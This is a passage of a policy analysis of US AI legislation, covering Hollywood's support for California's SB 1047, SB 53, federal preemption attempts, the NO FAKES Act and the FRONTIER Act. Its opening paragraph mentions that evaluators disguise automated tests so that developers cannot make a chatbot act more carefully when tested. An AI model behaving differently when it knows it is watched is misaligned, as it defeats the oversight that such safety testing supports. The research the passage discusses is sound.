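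The ban on disguised bots could also affect safety research. An outside evaluator may run automated tests on a chatbot while posing as an ordinary user, so that the developer cannot recognise the test and make the chatbot respond more carefully than usual. This arguably counts as disguising a bot as a human "in connection with a generative AI model or service", and the bill has no research exemption. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) raises a similar concern about cybersecurity researchers, journalists and archives. An exemption for good-faith testing would do publishers little harm.

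In late September the House bill was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since its introduction, and the Senate version arrived with only weeks of the session left. New York is further ahead. Press Gazette's *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* reported in August that both houses of the state's legislature had passed a bill protecting news sites, which needed only the governor's signature. The bill would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. Opponents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, and in late October Bailey and Vartanian still described it as a proposal.

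## Performers' support for AI safety bills

In September 2024 the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred well-known actors, directors and producers urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that dealt with disasters such as engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids. The bill contained nothing specifically for artists, and Newsom vetoed it. The union was later behind AB 412, whose listed supporters did not include the main safety groups.

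### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 with three sponsoring groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on extreme risks; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The nonprofit's main interest was a public computing cluster for researchers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters' accounts.

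The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. In mid-2024, California State Assembly staff estimated that this was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. According to a later summary by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), developers would have had to adopt a safety plan before training, assess the model's risks, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". The Assembly's version defined such harm to include mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on essential infrastructure.

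### Support after the bill had passed

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, and it reached Newsom at the end of August 2024. Performers played little visible part in its passage. The Assembly's list of supporters from that summer includes safety groups, start-ups and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU, but not SAG-AFTRA.

On 10 September the union called for support for the bill on X. On 11 September its letter to Newsom appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), alongside letters from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office. SAG-AFTRA described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons and called it "a measured first step". The union made this request while the two bills it most wanted, its own AB 2602 and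 AB 1836 on digital replicas, were still awaiting Newsom's signature.

Eight days later, voice actors linked safety and copyright more directly. *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress* (2024), a letter on the website of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, the training-data disclosure law. The signatories argued that the two together would make companies more transparent and accountable. The letter is one of the few documents from either side that ask for input transparency and protection against catastrophes in the same sentence.

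On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published their own letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024), the signatories also included Pedro Pascal, Ava DuVernay, Shonda Rhimes and the songwriter Diane Warren. They thanked Newsom for signing the replica bills the week before and wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone".

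SAG-AFTRA's president, its chief negotiator, its secretary-treasurer and 12 members of its national board also signed, as the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reported in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The union was then tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry.

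### Why a performers' union backed it

SAG-AFTRA based its case on harms its members had already suffered, including deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. Jason George, an actor and board member who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, told Lovely that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". The union argued that performers knew the dangers of AI "all too well" and that policymakers had a duty to protect them and the public.

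Performers' experience is better evidence of how AI companies behave than of the risk from pathogens. If companies would copy an actor's voice without asking, legislators have some reason to doubt that those companies will voluntarily guard against worse harms. But SB 1047 would have done little about the abuses SAG-AFTRA described, because deepfake tools need far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

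Labour ties probably made the decision easier. By the time of the veto, the unions supporting the bill included the state labour federation, the food workers' union UFCW and the Iron Workers, none of which had a particular stake in AI models that could help to make weapons. The performers' union had just fought employers over AI, so supporting other unions against technology companies was not a big change.

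Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, thought the performers were reacting to technology in general. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argued that they knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI". The comedian Adam Conover partly fits this description. In a video supporting the bill, he called talk of a robot uprising mostly "fluff and BS and marketing", but also said the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.

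Ball's description does not fit everyone. *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*, by the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, begins with the threat to their own livelihoods, then describes expanded access to biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and scientists' warnings of human extinction. They compare the bill to a seat belt, which people wear even though most journeys end safely. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to support the next safety bill, whereas someone who mainly wants to restrain technology companies may prefer a different bill.

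### Who organised the letters

The bill's sponsors sought famous supporters. In *Help spread the word!*, they asked creators and influencers to record short videos for their followers, and offered talking points, draft scripts and feedback. Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members.

An anonymous person in contact with the celebrities told Lovely that one of the signatories had written the letter of 24 September. Both accounts may be true, since campaigners can collect signatures for a letter they did not write. Lovely took the authorship as a sign of "genuine enthusiasm", but he was not a neutral observer. Astral Codex Ten describes him as an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many adherents among safety advocates.

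Gordon-Levitt also had connections to that world before the campaign. Astral Codex Ten says he is a long-time effective altruist and is married to Tasha McCauley, who was on OpenAI's board when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Because of these ties, his support is weak evidence of how far concern about catastrophic risk had spread through Hollywood on its own, though they do not make his views less sincere.

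### The companies that stayed out

The Assembly's analysis does not list the studios' association, the RIAA or the news publishers' groups as supporters or opponents. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sponsors counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters and named SAG-AFTRA, but no studio, record label or publisher. Rhimes and J.J. Abrams are powerful producers, but they signed as individuals.

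SB 1047 offered catalogue owners neither licence fees nor information about training data, so they had little reason to use their influence on it. News organisations were also occupied with a separate fight against the same technology companies. In August Newsom had brokered a deal to drop proposals to tax platforms such as Google and Meta to fund local journalism. Google and the state agreed to contribute money instead, partly for an AI accelerator. Leaders of several journalists' unions called the deal "disastrous".

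### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered where companies used a system and whether it made critical decisions. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody had opposed the bill for exempting small models, and that its supporters had offered the exemption to reassure start-ups.

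Newsom had publicly given a different reason the week before the performers' letter. At a Salesforce conference, he said he worried that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers and that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI. So he was already leaning towards a veto when the performers wrote to him.

The signatories' influence on Newsom depended largely on past loyalty. Hamill, Rhimes and Abrams had supported him against an attempt to recall him in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. But the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to fight the recall and helped organise the technology industry behind Newsom. Donations may not have decided the matter, since Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The signatories reminded Newsom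 that they had voted for him, but most were committed Democrats with no one else to support.

The bill also failed despite public support. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a survey whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. The celebrities could draw attention to the bill, but it already had the public's support and large majorities in the legislature, and the remaining obstacle was one politician, whom its opponents could lobby privately.

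The performers' success with the replica bills helped Newsom defend his veto of SB 1047. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days dealing with "specific, known risks". He did not name them, but he had signed both replica bills in that period. Before the veto, Lovely's source said that some of the celebrities already felt Newsom had "played them" by using the ceremony for the replica bills to suggest that he had signed everything they wanted. The suspicion is hard to test, because Newsom had good reason to sign the replica bills anyway. The studios' association had by then become neutral on both, according to Deadline's *Lawmakers Await Gavin Newsom's Signature on AI Legislation*. Nothing suggests that he would have signed SB 1047 without the replica bills.

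### The argument over allies

After the veto, safety advocates debated whether to seek more allies of this kind. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host in the effective altruist movement, asked whether they should join a "popular front" for a single large bill covering frontier models, actors' and unions' concerns, disinformation and AI ethics. Ball warned against it because he thought safety advocates were mostly pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention, and that an alliance with unions would turn their cause into a generic anti-technology one. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

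Astral Codex Ten answered that the bill's authors had already made many concessions and the industry had fought the bill anyway. It added that allies did not have to agree on everything, and that safety advocates should compare what Ball's side and the left were each offering.

Later events support parts of both arguments. Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which recommended more transparency in June 2025, and Wiener turned some of its recommendations into SB 53. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. It instead required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's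 world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

This was close to what Ball had proposed, and it became law. But the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, which supports Astral Codex Ten's doubt that a weaker version would win over the industry. Safety advocates also did not have to give up their union allies, since the labour federation, SEIU and the Iron Workers all supported SB 53.

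### Creative groups and later safety campaigns

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt promised to "fight in greater numbers" when similar legislation came to a vote. SAG-AFTRA also said it would keep working for safer AI. In the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), a spokesperson called for urgent regulation to avoid "inevitable catastrophes".

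Yet the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters, dated 9 September 2025, has 48 names, none of them a creative organisation. It includes safety groups, unions, children's advocates, a few technology companies and the California Democratic Party. The list predates the final vote, and SAG-AFTRA had joined the 2024 campaign only after that stage, so it could have written to Newsom later. A coalition did write to him, but the three members named in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* work on digital rights and technology policy. If performers helped SB 53, their support got much less publicity than it had the year before. Newsom needed less persuading, because the bill followed the advice of a panel he had appointed.

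New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but it is unclear what part, if any, creative organisations played in the campaign for it.

Gordon-Levitt had meanwhile turned to other dangers. In October 2025 he attacked Newsom for vetoing a bill on children's chatbots, and TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared' to Sign AI Regulation* described such chatbots as his particular concern that month. They are a safety issue in the ordinary sense, but a law to protect children from companion chatbots need not require anyone to test whether a model could help build a weapon.

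That same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Gordon-Levitt, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am signed as individuals, so their signatures committed nobody else. A union that endorses a bill can provide lobbyists, staff and a way to reach its members. SAG-AFTRA, for example, had publicised SB 1047 to its 160,000 members.

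The Creators Coalition on AI might have given performers who support AI safety bills an organisation, but only one of its four stated concerns, safeguards against deepfakes and misuse, comes close to the safety advocates' agenda. "Misuse" could include helping someone make a pathogen, but pairing it with deepfakes suggests a narrower meaning.

### Safety groups and creators' bills

Performers' own bills have drawn support mainly from groups with broad interests in technology. In 2026 SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050, which would require advertisers to disclose when a performer in an advertisement is synthetic. According to an analysis for the California State Senate, its supporters included TechEquity Action, which campaigns for technology to benefit people more equally, and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, both of which had supported SB 53. The Motion Picture Association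 opposed SB 1050, so performers were again closer to outside campaigners than to the studios.

The state labour federation has been the most consistent link between AI safety and creators' rights campaigns. It supported SB 1047, SB 53 and AB 412, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists it as a supporter of a bill on synthetic performers in advertising. The federation saw all these bills as attempts to hold technology companies to account, so it did not have to choose between the two causes. Groups that work mainly on extreme risks, such as the Center for AI Safety, do not appear among the supporters of AB 412 or in the published summaries of support for the advertising bill.

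The safety groups had practical reasons to stay out of copyright campaigns, because SB 1047's supporters disagreed about copyright. The bill's sponsors offered journalists an interview with Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons, which later opposed AB 412. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI has since sued to overturn AB 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another opponent of AB 412, had been willing to support SB 1047 if its author amended it. If the safety groups had campaigned for stricter copyright rules, they might have lost some of these allies without gaining a safety measure.

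### How few people the alliance depends on

Apart from joint opposition to federal preemption, the American alliance between creative workers and safety advocates depends largely on one union, SAG-AFTRA, and a few of its members. After the veto, the sponsors offered journalists five spokespeople from the performing arts: Ruffalo and the union officers and board members Joely Fisher, Frances Fisher, Sean Astin and Jason George. Joely Fisher also spoke at the launch of AB 412 in 2025, making her one of the few people to have campaigned publicly for both AI safety and copyright bills.

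Safety advocates benefit from relying on a union because its leaders can act quickly and speak for many people. Astin, whom SAG-AFTRA members elected president in 2025, had sent Newsom his own detailed letter about SB 1047 the year before, so the union has a leader who knows the safety argument well. But most members joined to protect their work and pay, and the union can put its limited lobbying resources into bills that do so directly, such as AB 412 and SB 1050. Safety advocates have seldom campaigned for those bills, so they have less to offer in return for the union's support.

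## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 although the bill contained nothing for performers. Creative groups had a reason of their own to join safety advocates in campaigning against federal preemption, because one clause in a federal bill could cancel state laws that each group supported. Congress could also offer creators a federal law in return for accepting the clause.

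### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to limit state AI laws was a clause in President Trump's 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, while letting them keep laws that "facilitate" it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, found the definitions so broad that they could cover almost any computational tool. The clause would not have replaced the suspended state laws with federal rules.

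Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate's version. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but their provisions have to concern federal money. Cruz therefore tied the ban to a federal broadband fund. He also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez warned that the Senate text could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

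Creative groups stood to lose state laws against digital replicas and AB 2013, which was due to take effect the following January. Safety advocates had fewer laws to defend, because California had not yet passed SB 53 and New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act. But they would have lost the chance of any state regulation for a decade, and Alvarez noted that industry leaders were predicting artificial general intelligence within that time.

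On 19 May, the campaign group Demand Progress and more than 140 other organisations combined the two sides' arguments in a letter to House leaders. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) lists the American Federation of Musicians, Mozilla and unions of technology workers and teachers among the signatories. The signatories warned of harms ranging from unfair rents to cyberattacks on infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons".

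Four days later, 33 members of the Human Artistry Campaign wrote to Senate leaders. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Human Artistry Campaign, 2025) said that cancelling state disclosure laws would make it "difficult or impossible" for artists to prove that developers had taken their work. It also mentioned deepfakes, discrimination and public safety. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the associations of independent record labels signed, but the RIAA, the film studios and the news publishers did not.

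The campaign's members did not object to preemption in principle, and they accepted that some rights need a national standard. They objected to overriding state laws before Congress "enacts a baseline of federal protection", which they said it normally does first. Many safety advocates take a similar position but want a different baseline. A federal law on voices and likenesses could satisfy many of the letter's signatories without requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

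### Tennessee's law and Blackburn's compromise

Tennessee had the best-known state law against digital replicas, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. It took effect in July 2024 and added voices to the names, photographs and likenesses that the state already protected. People can sue over an unauthorised imitation of their voice, and over tools whose primary purpose is to make such imitations. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

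Senator Blackburn of Tennessee also sponsored the NO FAKES Act, which would create a similar right nationally. On 29 June 2025 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban from ten years to five. States could have kept laws protecting a person's name, image, voice or likeness, along with some child-safety and consumer laws, if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The exemption was meant to cover laws like Tennessee's, although a company could still have argued that the state's rule on voice-imitation tools imposed such a burden. It would not have protected laws specifically requiring AI developers to disclose their training data or test their models.

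The compromise was the first attempt to give creators what they wanted in exchange for preemption, and it lasted about a day. Blackburn then said the clause could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it limited state AI laws.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with even Cruz in favour. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. He also sponsored NO FAKES, the creators' main federal bill, so support for that bill did not guarantee support for state AI laws.

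### Which groups moved which votes

The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Alvarez attributed the defeat to bad drafting and the constraints of the budget process, and argued that most senators did not oppose limiting state laws. Republican leaders later tried to revive the idea, which supports that view. The Senate's 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it, and after Blackburn changed sides few senators had reason to defend a losing clause.

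Creative groups can most plausibly claim credit for Blackburn's vote. She represented Nashville's music industry, had negotiated an exemption for likeness laws, and named creators among the people she wanted to protect. However, she named children first, and neither of the federal laws she asked for was mainly for creators. Child-safety campaigners have at least as good a claim to credit for changing her mind.

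Republican governors probably influenced other senators in their party. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a group of governors against the moratorium. They argued for the states' right to govern themselves, which could persuade a senator who cared little about songwriters or catastrophic risk.

Safety arguments appeared most clearly in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said in June that she had not known about the clause when she voted for the budget bill. She said she would have voted no because nobody could tell what AI would be able to do in ten years. The bill had passed by one vote, so a no vote from her would have defeated it. Her reasoning was close to the safety advocates', though she may have reached it without their help.

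### The executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. State legislators and attorneys general objected, and the text published on 7 December left it out. Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states that had them would lose access to some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but it can make it expensive for a state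 to defend one.

Colorado's experience suggests how this might work. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement before any court had ruled. Butler's group said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state already had doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

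The order also asked for a national law that would override conflicting state laws but spare state child-safety protections. It included no such exemption for creators, only a statement that the national framework should respect copyright.

### Two offers in one week

In March 2026 the White House and Blackburn each set out terms on which creators might accept preemption. The terms differed most on training.

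The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published on 20 March, stated the administration's belief that training AI on copyrighted material is lawful. It acknowledged that others disagree, and recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts and do nothing to affect their decision. The disclosure requirements in the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would not decide whether training is fair use, but they would give plaintiffs evidence, so a developer could cite this recommendation against both bills.

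In return, Congress would have considered two measures to help creators. One was a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. The other would let rightsholders bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, which could help photographers and small publishers, who have little power alone. But the White House did not want the legislation to address when a licence is required, and a collective has a weak bargaining position if developers can lawfully refuse to deal with it.

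The framework offered safety advocates less. It recommended that national security agencies acquire enough technical skill to understand frontier models, but did not propose requiring developers to test them or report incidents. States would lose the power to regulate AI development and to penalise developers when other people misuse their models. The second limit would remove liability, one of the safety advocates' main tools.

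Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, offered creators more. It included the NO FAKES Act and would have declared that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, which rightsholders were trying to establish in dozens of lawsuits. For safety advocates, it proposed a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems for severe risks. Lennett interprets this as an attempt to answer concerns about the state safety laws that the draft's preemption clause could override.

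Blackburn had grouped creators with children, conservatives and communities, the "4 Cs" of the conservative activist Mike Davis. The draft had provisions for each group, including the repeal of Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Each addition also brought new opponents. AI companies could not easily accept the fair use clause, and the White House had just asked Congress to leave that issue alone.

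The proposals that followed offered different things to each side.

| Proposal | State laws it would limit | For creators | For safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years and later five | Nothing at first; then an exemption for likeness laws | Nothing |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Those that the government challenges in court | A general reference to respecting copyright | Nothing |
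| White House framework (March 2026) | Laws on AI development and others that impose "undue burdens" | Likeness protection; possible collective bargaining | More expertise in national security agencies |
| Blackburn's draft (March 2026) | Conflicting AI laws | NO FAKES Act; unlicensed training not fair use | A federal testing programme |
| White House package (June 2026) | AI regulation, for three years | NO FAKES Act | No known provision |
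| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Nothing | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New state duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | Nothing | Audits, incident reports and a power to restrict dangerous models |

### The package that failed

By June the White House was negotiating directly with senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and NO FAKES in exchange for a three-year block on state AI regulation. Blackburn was leading the work on the text.

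The reported package had no fair use clause. In three months, the offer to creators had shrunk from a ruling against unlicensed training to protection for voices and faces. Performers and record labels would have gained, but novelists, photographers and newspapers would have gained very little and might have lost the state disclosure laws. A deal like this could therefore divide creative groups from one another as well as from safety advocates.

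The package collapsed over the summer. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico, reports that Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. The package also involved disputes over child safety and preemption, so support from every creative group would not have been enough to pass it.

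### The Great American AI Act

A second proposal for three years of preemption came from the House. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft included federal duties on frontier developers as an offer to safety advocates.

The draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these developers would also have had to hire independent auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body. The auditors would have checked twice a year whether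 each developer was following the law and had adequate safety plans, and would have had to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to federal and state prosecutors. The draft would also have required all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the center, and would have protected whistleblowers.

California's SB 53 requires no such audits, so the offer had real value. But Illinois was about to require them, and the federal duties to publish plans and submit to audits would have expired after three years, along with the preemption. Safety advocates would have given up permanent state laws for a temporary federal one, hoping Congress would renew it.

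The draft would have blocked state rules "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defined development as whatever a developer does or directs before deployment, which includes collecting training data, so a law about training data would count as a law about development. The sponsors also read the draft this way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt, together with part of a California law on watermarking AI content.

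AB 412, which was still before the California Senate, was a harder case. It would have required developers to answer requests from rightsholders after a model was on the market, and a state could have argued that answering requests is not development. A developer would have replied that the law concerned only how it had built the model, and would probably have had the better argument, since the sponsors had already included AB 2013 in the ban.

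State laws on digital replicas were safer from the draft's limits because they mostly punish people who make or distribute an imitation, which happens after deployment, and because the draft exempted laws of general application. Tennessee's rule on tools was more exposed, since it can make a company liable for what it built.

The draft treated safety advocates better than rightsholders. It would have replaced state safety laws with federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce, but it would have removed AB 2013 without replacing it with a federal disclosure law. Obernolte and Trahan may simply have regarded copyright as another committee's business. Even so, the draft would have settled safety advocates' claims partly to the detriment of rightsholders, the reverse of Blackburn's compromise in 2025.

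### Who opposed it

Safety groups rejected the offer. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not justify overriding the states.

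On 18 June more than a hundred organisations asked congressional leaders to drop the draft. The signatories of the letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), included Steinhauser's group, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, large public-service unions, children's campaigners and a substantial number of creative groups. Among the creative groups were the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Music Artists Coalition, two songwriters' and composers' societies and small arts organisations from Maine to North Carolina. Six of the creative groups had also signed the Human Artistry Campaign's letter the year before.

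The signatories argued that states cannot regulate what a model does without regulating how a company trains it. If a state forbids AI systems from guiding users through building a bioweapon, the developer has to change its training to comply, and can then claim that the state is regulating development. This objection is especially strong for safety laws and weaker for replica laws, although the letter listed the ELVIS Act and California's AB 1836 among the protections at stake.

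They also pointed to the cost of litigation. A state attorney general with a small budget might decline to enforce a valid law if defendants could argue about preemption for years. This would hurt an artist relying on AB 2013, which has no penalty of its own, at least as much as a safety regulator.

More than 150 state legislators from both parties had made a similar case in a letter to Congress two days earlier. The signatories included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 412, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. The letter listed measures on models trained on copyrighted works among the state laws at risk.

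SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy did not sign the letter of 18 June, though both had opposed the 2025 moratorium. On the same day the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on NO FAKES, which the academy supports and which performers had wanted for years. Blackburn, the bill's leading Republican backer, was then negotiating to combine it with preemption. That gave both groups a reason to avoid a public quarrel over preemption. But the House draft was a separate proposal, and either group may have objected privately or not been asked to sign, so their absence is only weak evidence that the alliance was dividing.

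### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would give everyone in the US, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the version before the committee would require online platforms to take down AI imitations that the person portrayed had not licensed. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints.

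The committee approved the bill unanimously, which is unusual for AI legislation. The range of supporters helps explain the vote. The record labels, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI endorsed an earlier version of NO FAKES, and so did the studios' association, although it fought California's replica bills. Studios and labels distribute their work in every state, so they prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules.

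The version of the bill introduced in 2025 would itself have overridden state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. It exempted state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, and laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Tennessee's law and California's two replica laws would have survived, but Arkansas's, passed in 2025, probably would not have survived in full. States would have lost the power to extend protection for expressive works as the technology changed. Many creative groups accepted these terms for replicas while opposing a general ban on state AI laws, which is consistent with their demand for a federal baseline first.

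The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the 2025 version because it would require platforms to remove material after a complaint, filter out later copies and take down tools that could produce replicas. The foundation also warned that a person could obtain an anonymous uploader's identity without proving a violation to a judge.

The filters are the most serious problem. The bill allows parody, satire and news, but software that recognises a politician's voice cannot reliably tell whether the speaker is being mocked. A platform facing a penalty of hundreds of thousands of dollars has an incentive to remove doubtful cases. Supporters can answer that a singer whose voice appears in thousands of uploads cannot complain about each one. A court process for disputed removals would reduce the harm, but it would be slow, and political satire loses its point within days.

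Cruz raised similar concerns on 30 September, when Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. Cruz, who had voted for NO FAKES in committee, said it might apply to satirical sites such as The Onion and the AI images that Trump shares. He offered to work with Blackburn on it, "but at least as of now, I object". Chris Coons, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

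Safety advocates would lose from NO FAKES only if its sponsors added a ban on state safety laws to win votes or a presidential signature, as Blackburn and the White House tried to do in June.

### A narrower bill and a new Congress

Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from their June draft. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes preemption that covers only what the bill regulates. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" may spare laws already in force. The bill would also let the government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Safety advocates had sought a similar power to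 stop a model in SB 1047.

Training data falls outside all three areas, so AB 2013 would survive. The sponsors may have narrowed the clause to answer the June letters, though a wide range of critics had also complained about it. The change removed the creative groups' main reason to fight the bill. Safety advocates still have to decide whether the bill's federal powers are worth the loss of further state laws, and they can expect less help from the creative groups if they oppose it.

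Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. That is close to what the signatories of the June letter had requested. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective, for example when a state requires more frequent audits but a narrower range of tests.

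A ban on state AI laws with nothing in return now has very little chance of becoming law. But Trump can still veto whatever Democrats pass, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects his administration to keep a light-touch policy. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours such a policy. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters of safety legislation may have to offer the White House some preemption of state laws to get a bill signed. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that a federal standard could follow the elections while differences between state laws remain.

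NO FAKES has a better chance of becoming law by itself, because the White House asked for likeness protection in its framework. Cruz will lose his committee chair in January but can still object to unanimous consent, so the new Democratic leaders would have to find time for a full debate and 60 votes to end it. Safety advocates would benefit if the bill passed, even if they don't care about its contents, because supporters of preemption could no longer offer creators a likeness law in exchange for accepting preemption.

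## What the disclosure rules reveal in practice

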